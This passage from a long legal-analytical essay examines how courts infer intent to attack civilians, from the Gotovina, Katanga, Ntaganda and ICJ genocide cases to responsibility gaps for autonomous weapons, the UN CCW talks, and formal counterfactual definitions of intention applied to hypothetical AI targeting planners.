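The majority's reasoning is also weaker for the three smaller towns, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac. The majority accepted that there was no sign of moving military targets in these towns, so shells that landed far from fixed targets could be lawful misses only if the artillery was very inaccurate. It did not say how inaccurate the artillery would have had to be.

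Ariav criticises both the trial and appeal judges for missing a rare chance to explain the law of targeting. In his view, they did not set out their legal reasoning consistently or explain how a criminal court should apply the law of armed conflict. The appeal judges held that the trial judges had no basis for their 200-metre margin of error, but expressly took no position on how much inaccuracy is acceptable when firing artillery into a town.

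The trial also lacked most of the indicators that had helped convict Galić. The defence said that the prosecution had offered no evidence of civilian casualties in the four towns, and the prosecution said this was because of how it had framed the charges. Without particular victims, the judges could not consider what people were wearing or doing, or whether anyone had kept firing at them. They had to rely mainly on where shells had landed.

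### The ICC's cases

The ICC's convictions for attacking civilians come mainly from ground attacks by armed groups on villages and camps, in which the attackers could often see their victims. In the Katanga case, the judges said they could infer an attacker's intention from the methods he used, the number and status of the victims, and whether the attack discriminated against a particular group. They held that an indiscriminate attack may count as an attack on civilians, especially when the harm is so great that the attackers seem to have meant it. But it does not count automatically, because the attackers' intention is decisive. In 2014 the judges sentenced Katanga to 12 years as an accessory to the attack on Bogoro.

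The Ntaganda judges took a somewhat wider view in 2019, holding that the crime can include firing at an area without selecting a military target if the attacker knows that civilians are there. They also had stronger evidence of orders than the judges in Galić's case. Commanders had used a Swahili phrase, *kupiga na kuchaji*, which their troops understood as an order to attack all members of the Lendu ethnic group, including civilians, and loot their property. The appeal judges upheld Ntaganda's conviction and 30-year sentence in 2021.

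The court's October 2025 conviction of Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Darfur militia leader known as Ali Kushayb, fits the same pattern. The judges convicted him of 27 crimes, including directing attacks against civilians. His men had attacked villages on the ground in 2003 and 2004, murdering and raping the inhabitants, so the judges did not have to infer what a distant gun crew or a pilot had been aiming at.

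Judges have found aerial and artillery attacks harder to assess, even at the warrant stage, which requires only reasonable grounds. When the ICC issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Israel's former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024, the judges said they could identify only two incidents from the prosecution's material as attacks intentionally directed against civilians.

Courts have hardly tested the crime of causing clearly excessive harm. The ICC has not convicted anyone of it, although its warrants over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network include the charge. The ICTY treated disproportionate attacks mainly as evidence for other charges, as with the football match. The trial judges in Gotovina found it disproportionate to shell places in Knin where the Serb leader Milan Martić might have been. The appeal judges objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed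 the military advantage.

The European Court of Human Rights, which judges states rather than individuals, can find a violation without deciding who had a guilty mind. In July 2025 it ruled on the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, which killed 298 people. It found that someone had intentionally fired the missile at the aircraft, probably mistaking it for a military plane. Even so, it held Russia responsible, in part because nobody had taken measures to identify military targets accurately.

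### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, faces a similar problem in genocide cases. Genocide requires intent to destroy a protected group, and governments seldom announce it. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the court said a pattern of conduct can prove this intent only if it could point to nothing else. In 2015, in Croatia's case against Serbia, it explained that genocidal intent must be the only inference one could reasonably draw from the acts.

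The rival explanation may itself be criminal. In the Croatian case, the ICJ accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured Croats, but concluded that their aim was to force the Croats out of the territory. The genocide claim failed because forcing people out, though it may be a grave crime, is not the same as intending to destroy them as a group.

In Serbia's counter-claim over Operation Storm, the ICJ was unable to find that Croatia had shelled the Krajina towns indiscriminately in order to cause civilian casualties. It relied on the Gotovina acquittal, which rested partly on doubts about a margin of error, and said that it would depart from the ICTY's findings on such a matter only in exceptional circumstances.

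The standard is now disputed in the genocide cases against Myanmar and Israel. In 2023 Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom intervened together in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, which the ICJ heard in January 2026. They asked the court not to set the threshold so high that it could hardly ever find genocide, and to compare genocidal intent only with explanations the evidence reasonably supports. Otherwise, a state could defeat the inference by suggesting a military purpose, however implausible, for each attack.

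The word "only" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that destroying the group was one of the state's aims, or that destroying the group must have been its sole aim. Kamm's point that one act can have both a military and a genocidal aim supports the first reading. So does the ordinary rule for circumstantial evidence, which requires certainty that the accused had a particular intention, even if he had others too. The second reading would make genocide almost impossible to prove during a war, because an army nearly always has some military aim as well.

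In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from Israel's conduct in Gaza. Israel rejected the report. It says its aims are to defeat Hamas and free the hostages, and it cites its evacuation warnings and the aid it has let in as evidence that it has no intent to destroy Palestinians. Even on the more lenient reading of "only", the ICJ would have to decide whether these military aims could reasonably explain the whole pattern of conduct, since their existence alone would not be enough to answer the charge.

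### Whether the proof is too hard

Critics of these courts argue that they punish only the crudest attacks. When men kill villagers with machetes, the wounds are evidence of what they intended, but an air force that bombs a block of flats can usually name a military target, produce a worksheet and withhold the cockpit recordings. Ariav cites William Fenrick, a lawyer who had worked on the ICTY prosecutor's staff and predicted that the tribunal's prosecutors would be reluctant to bring borderline cases. If prosecutors avoid such cases, judges cannot clarify the law, and unclear law gives prosecutors another reason to avoid them.

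The usual reply is that a criminal conviction should be hard to obtain. A court that sends a general to prison for 24 years because of an unexplained 200-metre limit treats him unfairly, whatever he intended. Lawful attacks also kill civilians, so judges who inferred unlawful intent from deaths alone would convict some commanders who had obeyed the law.

The reply justifies the standard of proof but not the poor evidence that courts often receive. Gotovina's trial judges noted that they had not received detailed evidence on the factors that affect accuracy, although engineers can test guns and calculate the effects of wind and distance. Courts could get better evidence without lowering the standard of proof. Prosecutors could have commissioned those tests and calculations for each weapon and town, and states could require their forces to keep targeting records and hand them over to courts.

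The reply is also weaker when nobody faces prison. A court deciding whether a state must pay compensation or change its procedures can reasonably accept less certainty. For genocide, however, the ICJ demands fully conclusive evidence even in cases against states, because the accusation is so grave.

The officer who bombed the rocket store to kill its residents would probably escape conviction after one strike. The rockets were there, his bomb hit the building he had chosen, and his written order mentioned only the rockets. A judge could not rule out that he had simply wanted the higher chance of success. Suppose he then attacked five more stores, always waited until the residents were at home, and twice cancelled a strike because they had left, although the rockets were still there. Each night attack might have a military explanation, but the two cancelled strikes would be very hard to explain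 if he was aiming only at the rockets. However, a prosecutor would have to find out about the cancelled strikes before using them as evidence.

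## Whose intention counts when a weapon chooses its targets

The officer who cancelled two strikes because the residents had left showed his aim by the targets and times he chose. With an autonomous weapon system, part of that choice happens after launch, because the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If it hits civilians, the person who launched it may not have known they were there.

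Automation can enter targeting in three ways, and present law examines a different decision in each.

| | Who or what picks the individual target | Whose state of mind matters most | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends targets | The officer who approves the strike | That officer's | When he approves it |
| A weapon selects targets within set limits | The weapon, from a class of targets a human has defined | The commander's, and that of any operator who can still stop the attack | At launch, and until the last chance to stop |
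| A system plans towards a goal | The system, which also picks the means | The commander's | When he sets the goal and limits, and whenever he learns what the system is doing |

An officer who relies on software to recommend targets is still the attacker, just as he would be if an analyst had given him a list. But he may know little about the target beyond what the software tells him. Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) cites +972 Magazine's report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. One of the magazine's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called its systems tools for analysts. If the source is right, an officer could sincerely believe that each target was a fighter without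 any reason of his own to think so. Bo thinks the speed and scale of targeting with such software create even more potential for error than autonomous weapons do.

A planning system leaves more questions open. Suppose a commander tells one to stop supplies reaching the front for a week, and it bombs a market where lorry drivers eat. A court would ask what the commander intended and foresaw when he gave the instruction. If earlier plans had included markets as targets and he approved the same instruction again, he could hardly claim to be surprised. Whether the system itself can aim at anything is a separate question.

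### A weather radar

Loitering munitions circle over an area until their sensors find a target, then dive onto it. Armies first used them to hunt radars within a set area and time (Gaeta 2024, *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*). Some newer types attack other objects, or people.

Suppose a commander in a war between two states orders a strike on the enemy's air-defence radars. An operator launches a loitering munition that will search a square 20 kilometres across for two hours and attack any radar transmitting in a particular frequency band. A civilian weather radar uses the same band. The munition destroys it and kills a technician.

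The alleged responsibility gap arises like this:

1. To convict anyone of attacking civilians or civilian objects, a prosecutor must show that he directed an attack at them and knew they were civilian.
2. The commander was aiming at air-defence radars and did not know that the munition would find the weather radar.
3. The operator carried out the order and never saw the target.
4. The programmers finished their work before the war and were not trying to hit anyone.
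5. The munition is not a person, so no court can try it.
6. Therefore nobody is guilty of directing an attack at the radar or the technician.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general version of this argument, which Gaeta summarises. He argued that machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings will make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can foresee. People must therefore either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible. The radar-hunting munition can produce this gap in responsibility without learning anything, because the argument depends only on the commander not knowing what it would hit.

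The second step is therefore the most important, and it depends on the facts. Suppose the search area contains four enemy radars and the weather radar, and the munition is equally likely to attack any that is transmitting. If all five are on, it has a 20% chance of attacking the weather radar. But military crews switch their radars off when they fear attack, while the weather radar runs all day. If each enemy radar is on half the time, independently of the others, the chance rises to about 39%. If each is on only a tenth of the time, the chance is about 82%.

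A commander who knows these figures takes a serious risk, but even at 82% he isn't practically certain of hitting the weather radar. If he knows that the enemy has switched off all four of its radars for the next two hours, the weather radar is the only thing the munition can find. He has then chosen it just as if he had typed in its coordinates, so there is no gap.

A prosecutor could also compare the launch to firing into an area without selecting a military target, which the Ntaganda judges said can count as an attack on civilians. The comparison is imperfect because this commander limited the attack to radars, and most radars in the area were military.

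Even if the commander committed no crime, he may have failed to take precautions. Gaeta cites the military lawyer William Boothby, who argues that a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian objects from military ones is not indiscriminate by nature if its users intend to use it only where and when no relevant civilian objects are present. The main precaution with this munition is therefore to draw the search area properly. The commander could have looked up the weather radar's location and excluded it.

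### The programmers

Gaeta thinks that programmers cannot, in principle, be responsible for war crimes when a weapon malfunctions, because they usually work in peacetime and their work has no link to a particular conflict. Bo disagrees. She argues that programmers help to decide how a weapon will comply with the law and that their control continues while others use it. In her view, they could be responsible if they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime.

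Gaeta's reason is weaker for programmers who update software during a war. If an engineer uses data from the front to change the munition's frequency filter after the fighting starts, his work is clearly linked to the conflict. A prosecutor would still have to prove his state of mind, and an engineer who misread a table of frequencies did not mean to attack a weather radar.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta also raises the possibility that, if this duty applied to the individuals who develop or buy weapons, a serious failure to perform it might make them criminally responsible. She leaves the idea for others to explore.

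### Would recklessness be enough?

Bo proposed a partial remedy in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), which deals with semi-autonomous weapons and targeting-support software. She argued that courts could better address the wrong if the crime of attacking civilians covered recklessness or *dolus eventualis*. They could then convict someone who knowingly accepted the risk that an AI-supported attack would kill civilians. In the radar case, this would cover a commander who knew about the weather radar, thought the munition might well attack it, and launched anyway.

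The remedy has to avoid Ohlin's objection that a wide reading of intent makes lawful strikes criminal. Haque's version, in which recklessness applies only to whether the victims are civilians, avoids it. This version might cover the radar case if an order to attack any radar in the area counts as an order to attack each one. It would not cover the commander if he directed the attack only at the enemy's radars.

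Bo concedes that her remedy would not work in most situations where people and machines share the targeting. Nobody can accept a risk without recognising it, and automation changes what people know. An officer who has approved a hundred accurate recommendations may not think about the chance that the next one is wrong. A commander whose supplier assured him that the munition could recognise weather radars may not see any risk. A court could convict either of them only under a negligence standard, based on what they should have noticed.

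### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

In a 2023 article that Bo discusses, Kevin Jon Heller, who debated intent with Ohlin, responded to worries about the gap by pointing out that human soldiers already leave the same one. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime by destroying it. A soldier also commits none if he fires a normally reliable cruise missile with no reason to suspect a fault, and it malfunctions and kills civilians. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap. He expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do, partly because they lack human biases and negative emotions, so the gap might shrink.

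Bo's 2025 reply disputes the comparison. Armies rarely publish figures on how often their people misidentify targets, so nobody has a reliable human error rate to compare with a machine's. Accuracy in tests depends on the data sample and may not carry over to a new battlefield. Object recognition tests also leave out much of what the law requires, such as judging whether a fighter is surrendering or a building has a military use.

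Bo also argues that nobody can neatly separate human errors from machine errors. People select and label the data that train a system, and the system's output then influences an officer's decision. If the officer approves a mistaken target, his error may be the predictable result of much earlier choices. Blame can then end up in the wrong place, as in civil aviation, where studies Bo cites found that responsibility for accidents still focused on pilots as automatic systems took over more of the flying.

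Heller is right that critics should not compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary army that always punishes its mistakes. Nobody faced criminal charges after the attacks on the hospital in Kunduz and the car in Kabul. But a lower error rate does not guarantee a smaller accountability gap, and Heller's argument also requires fewer mistaken attacks in total. Suppose human crews misidentify 5% of 1,000 targets, while an autonomous system misidentifies only 2% but is so fast that the army attacks 4,000 targets. Mistaken attacks would rise from 50 to 80.

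Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that identical autonomous weapons are likely to share flaws, so a whole fleet could fail together. This could be catastrophic on the first day, but it makes later excuses less plausible. If a commander launches another munition after reading a report that the model attacks weather radars, he can't say he did not foresee such an attack.

Bo does not think the gap is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm and partly to a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm. She expects future cases to depend more on what people could foresee and whether they failed to supervise or stop a weapon, because humans will increasingly oversee attacks without carrying out each step. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-supported targeting.

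If an operator saw the munition turn towards the weather radar and had time to cancel the attack but didn't, the case would be easy to judge morally but harder under the Rome Statute, which has no general rule on crimes by omission apart from the responsibility of superiors. The prosecution might have to persuade the judges that letting the attack continue was a way of directing it.

### Who carries out the attack

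Arguments about the responsibility gap usually concern state of mind, but a crime also requires an act. If the munition, and not the commander, attacked the weather radar, he didn't commit the act the crime requires, and his intentions would hardly matter.

Gaeta rejects this possibility. She notes that modern criminal law is about human action and will, although medieval and early modern courts sometimes put animals on trial. She argues that the user of an autonomous weapon is always the one who carries out the attack, even in "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term for attacks on people or things that the operator did not mean to hit.

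Gaeta's conclusion is convincing for the decision to attack. The commander sent an explosive device into an area to destroy something, and the attack is still his if the device waits an hour before diving. The Ntaganda judges' definition of directing an attack also requires that he selected the weather radar, which is less clear. He had air-defence radars in mind, but he gave the munition a broader description that also fitted the weather radar. Prosecutors would still have to prove the required intent.

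Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it cannot have a guilty mind. The doctrine therefore cannot make a commander liable for what a munition does, though some people would use it that way, treating the munition as one of his soldiers.

### Responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible even if every individual is innocent. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rule that a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The rule itself does not require fault, though particular obligations, such as the prohibition of genocide, may require it. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each side in a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations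 where appropriate.

Gaeta considers it unquestionable that when a state's armed forces use an autonomous weapon, what the weapon does is attributable to that state, even if the user did not intend it. Otherwise, she warns, it could become almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the rules on attacks.

But an injured party must also prove a breach. The commander's state probably failed to take feasible precautions if he ignored a public register of weather radars, but it may have broken no rule if the weather service had set up a mobile radar that morning without telling anyone. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly when it held Russia responsible for the downing of flight MH17, partly because of the failure to identify targets accurately.

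Magdalena Pacholska, a lawyer who writes on military AI, argued in the *Israel Law Review* in 2023 that states ordinarily remain responsible through the commander who authorises a weapon's use. But if armies ever field systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework, she thinks it might be fairer to treat those systems as agents of the state, much like its organs.

One advantage of comparing the system to a state organ is that a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, so it could not avoid responsibility by showing that the system had exceeded the limits its commander set. But if Gaeta is right about attribution, the state is already responsible without this comparison. Treating the system as an agent also complicates cases of mistake. The lawfulness of an attack often depends on what the attacker reasonably believed, so a court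 might have to decide what the system believed.

Holding a state responsible can lead to compensation or an order to change procedures, but not to a prison sentence. Victims also need a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

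A group of government experts spent 30 days between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still fits this description if a human sets its target parameters, so the radar-hunting munition would probably qualify.

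The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. The draft takes Gaeta's side on responsibility, holding that states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

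The experts changed the text before adopting their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The complaint appears in an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

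Before the review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules on these weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports.

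On 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and may recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But states have not committed to negotiating one, and the consensus rule will still let opponents block it in 2028.

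The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The radar-hunting munition does not target people, so it might remain legal under such a ban if its users could predict its effects well enough. Restrictions on where and when it could be used would then matter most.

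### US policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the people who use the weapons must comply with the law of war. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

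The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most new systems before development and again before deployment. The exceptions include some weapons that defend bases and ships against fast attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is departmental policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, although it must tell Congress about changes.

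The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that are consistent with "commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or seek further human input. A munition can easily check whether two hours have passed or whether it has left its search area. But if its sensors cannot tell a weather radar from an air-defence radar, it cannot detect that it is about to attack something its commander never meant to hit.

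## Testing whether an autonomous system aims at harm

A planning system ordered to stop supplies might bomb a market because lorries park there, or because killing the people who eat there raises the score it optimises. The commander's intentions don't settle which reason it acted on, since he set only the goal. If engineers could tell the two apart, they could make the system reject plans that aim at civilians. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) suggests that an accepted definition of intent for algorithms would also make it harder for their owners to claim ignorance of what an algorithm intended, and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

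Intention normally suggests a mind. Ashton answers that companies can already commit crimes, and that New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food. He admits that the intentions of the people in a company could explain the first example.

Computer scientists can define intention by the reason for a choice, which leaves open whether a system has a mind, but they have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls defining intention an open problem and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

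### Intention as the reason for a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed definition of intention. An agent (anything that chooses between actions) intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. The shopkeeper who burned his own shop for the insurance would have had no reason to light the fire if the insurer had paid anyway, so he intended the payment. He would still have lit it if the tenant's flat had been certain to burn anyway, so the destruction of the flat was a side effect.

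People often act for several reasons at once. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, but she wouldn't give for only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed one of them whether or not she gave, she might still give to get the others, so the definition has to consider sets of outcomes. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but that isn't one of her reasons for giving.

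The formal version describes the agent's situation as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. One variable is the agent's decision and at least one is its utility, the score it tries to maximise. The agent follows a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. It intentionally causes an outcome O if:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y, which π produces in a set of situations W that includes the actual one;
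2. there is an alternative policy π′ for which E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as under π in W];
3. no smaller Y or W satisfies this inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the score the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the score it would expect from the alternative if somebody guaranteed that the outcomes in Y would turn out as they do under π. If the guarantee makes the alternative at least as good, Y contains enough to explain the choice. Requiring the smallest such set removes outcomes that aren't needed to explain the choice, such as the newsletter.

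The situations in W are needed because an agent can get what it wants by luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine sails into the mines anyway, the spy gets what he wanted but has not intentionally caused it.

One formal proof shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision actually causes it. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the decision to the agent's score. A planner whose model shows a block of flats as empty therefore cannot intend to kill the residents, just as an officer who honestly believes a house is a military post does not intend to kill the family inside.

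### Two planners at the rocket store

Suppose two planning systems must choose between the officer's large bomb (Option A) and small bomb (Option B). Planner 1 gets 100 points for destroying the rockets and loses 1 point per death. Planner 2 also gets 100 points for destroying the rockets but *gains* 2 points per death. In their models, the destruction of the rockets and the deaths are separate effects of the bomb, and the expected deaths are exact numbers. The calculations leave out W, which would not change the results here.

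| | Planner 1 | Planner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 95 − 8 = 87 | 95 + 16 = 111 |
| Option B | 80 − 1 = 79 | 80 + 2 = 82 |
| B with A's 95% chance of destruction guaranteed | 95 − 1 = 94 | 95 + 2 = 97 |
| B with A's eight deaths guaranteed | 80 − 8 = 72 | 80 + 16 = 96 |
| B with both guaranteed | 95 − 8 = 87 | 95 + 16 = 111 |

Both planners choose the large bomb. If Planner 1 were guaranteed the higher chance of destruction with either bomb, the small bomb's score would rise to 94, above the large bomb's 87, and it would choose the small bomb instead. Planner 1 therefore chooses the large bomb only for its higher chance of destruction and does not intend the deaths.

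For Planner 2, guaranteeing the destruction raises the small bomb's score only to 97 points, and guaranteeing the deaths raises it only to 96. The small bomb matches the large bomb's 111 points only if both are guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that explains the choice of the large bomb therefore includes the deaths, which means Planner 2 intends them.

A simpler test would not detect this. Planner 2 would still choose the large bomb if that bomb killed nobody, by 95 to 82. It would also choose the large bomb if eight people were going to die whichever bomb it dropped, by 111 to 96. In both versions of the test, the deaths seem to make no difference to the choice.

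*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls Ward and colleagues' definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic" and turns it into a practical question: would the agent have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed to happen anyway? For Planner 2, the answer is no for both the deaths and the destruction of the rockets. Someone who relied on this question alone would conclude that Planner 2 intended neither when it dropped the bomb.

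The full definition also has a weakness. Suppose another planner has only one bomb, which is certain to destroy the store and kill eight people. The planner gains 100 points if the store is destroyed and half a point per death, and loses 5 points for using the bomb. Attacking scores 99 and not attacking scores 0, so the planner attacks. If the store were certain to be destroyed anyway, not attacking would score 100 and the planner would not attack. Under the definition, the store's destruction alone therefore explains the attack, and the deaths are not intended even though the planner gains points for them.

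If using the bomb subtracts 3 points instead of 5, attacking scores 101. The guarantee of destruction is then no longer enough to explain the attack, so Ward and colleagues' definition counts the deaths as intended. Kamm's test for human attackers, under which harm is intended if it gave any reason to attack, would count the deaths as intended in both cases, because the planner gains 4 points from them either way. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what is needed to explain a choice, so it can miss a small reward for killing.

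Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, which doesn't use the system's score. Under this definition, a system intends outcomes if it changes its policy once they are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always maximises its expected score and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher score. Planner 2 shows why they need the last condition. With both outcomes guaranteed, the bombs tie at 111, and a planner that broke ties in favour of the large bomb would not change its behaviour.

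### Choosing what to compare the attack with

The idea of a smallest set comes from an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, because he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were protected, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were protected. Under a test that considered each death separately, he would have intended neither.

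Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the smallest set of variables that an agent intends to affect, then ask which values of those variables it intends to bring about. The second step is necessary because a surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. They conclude that the agent intends the best value it considers possible.

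That answer works badly for Planner 2. If the large bomb might kill anywhere from none to 30 people, Planner 2's best possible value is 30. When eight people die, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that Planner 2 intended 30 deaths but not the eight it caused. Ward and colleagues object that the definition can also count an agent as intending something it cannot influence. In their example, a video app scores points for viewing time, so its best result is that the user falls asleep with it running. The earlier definition implies that the app intends this, although nothing it recommends sends anyone to sleep. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids both problems because it considers the outcomes the agent actually causes in each situation.

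Both definitions compare the chosen action with a *reference set* of alternatives, which someone has to choose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He saves George because saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He intended only to save George if the alternative is doing nothing, but he also intended to spare his shoes if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim.

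A planner might similarly choose the large bomb because the small one is expensive. Comparing the attack only with not attacking would show that it aimed at the rockets but could hide that it also aimed to save money by accepting more harm to the residents. Comparing it only with using the small bomb can hide an intentional killing. Suppose one resident would die whichever bomb fell, and Planner 2 gains 2 points from his death. Choosing the large bomb over the small one doesn't change whether he dies, so on that comparison Planner 2 does not intentionally kill him, but on a comparison with not attacking, it does. An investigator should therefore make both comparisons.

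### Ashton's legal criteria

Ashton starts from criminal law, mainly English and American. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result doesn't have to be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

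The aim can be explicit or implicit. An agent has an implicit aim if another available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this definition on the grounds that courts cannot observe what a defendant was thinking. If someone points a gun he knows is loaded at another person's head and fires, a court will hardly accept that he did not aim to harm anyone.

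But under this clause, Planner 1 counts as aiming at the residents' deaths, even though it loses a point for each, because it chose the large bomb when the small one was less likely to kill them. Choosing the small bomb would count too, because not attacking would have been safer still. Almost any strike near civilians would count as an attempt to kill them, which is the result Ohlin warned of. Ashton describes a milder form of the problem, in which a very safe self-driving car might never leave the garage. He says that a system would have to balance avoiding harm against its task. In war, the proportionality rule governs that balance.

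*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) also defines oblique intent, which corresponds to what lawyers call knowledge. It uses the traditional example of an owner who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he does not directly intend to kill the passengers. Ashton therefore adds that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds some high threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action also achieves its intended result.

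The second possibility covers unreliable weapons. If the plane bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the owner's plan works. The small bomb at the rocket store could be similar. Suppose it has an 80% chance of reaching the rockets, and would certainly kill somebody if it did and nobody if it missed. The chance of a death would be 80%, perhaps too low to count as practical certainty, but it would be 100% if the attack succeeded.

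This test is easier to apply because it requires no information about the system's score. But, like any test based on knowledge alone, it cannot separate lawful from unlawful strikes.

All these criteria assume that the system foresees results. But some systems learn by model-free reinforcement learning, in which trial and error makes rewarded actions more frequent without giving the system an explicit model of their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tests such systems against Antony Duff's account, under which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This account doesn't expressly require planning. A reward for a result could stand in for wanting it, and training makes the system favour actions that tend to produce it. The paper concedes that applying the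 account this way may stretch the word "belief", since a system without a model cannot know whether the result is possible.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* looks for intent in the design instead. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This test works well if an engineer gave Planner 2 its 2 points per death to make it kill. If the same scoring emerged from careless training, nobody designed it to produce deaths, but the planner still chooses bombs partly because they kill people.

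### Removing the people harmed

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes a program that checks actions against a version of the doctrine. Under this version, an action must not be forbidden, and its good effects must exceed its bad ones by more than a set amount. The agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good. The agent must also wish it did not have to act, but the program omits this condition because it requires a kind of counterfactual reasoning that is hard to automate.

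To decide whether a harm is a means, the program removes the people or things involved in the harm from its description of the world. If the good effect still follows, the harm was only a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. Switching the trolley to another track kills one person there, but the two would survive even if that track were empty, so the program permits the switch. Pushing someone in front of the trolley also saves the two, but nothing would stop the trolley without that person, so the program forbids the push.

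The test gives the expected answers for the two officers who bomb the rocket store. If the residents were removed, the first officer's bomb would still destroy the rockets, but the second officer's plan would fail, because bombing an empty block would not frighten other neighbourhoods into refusing to house rockets.

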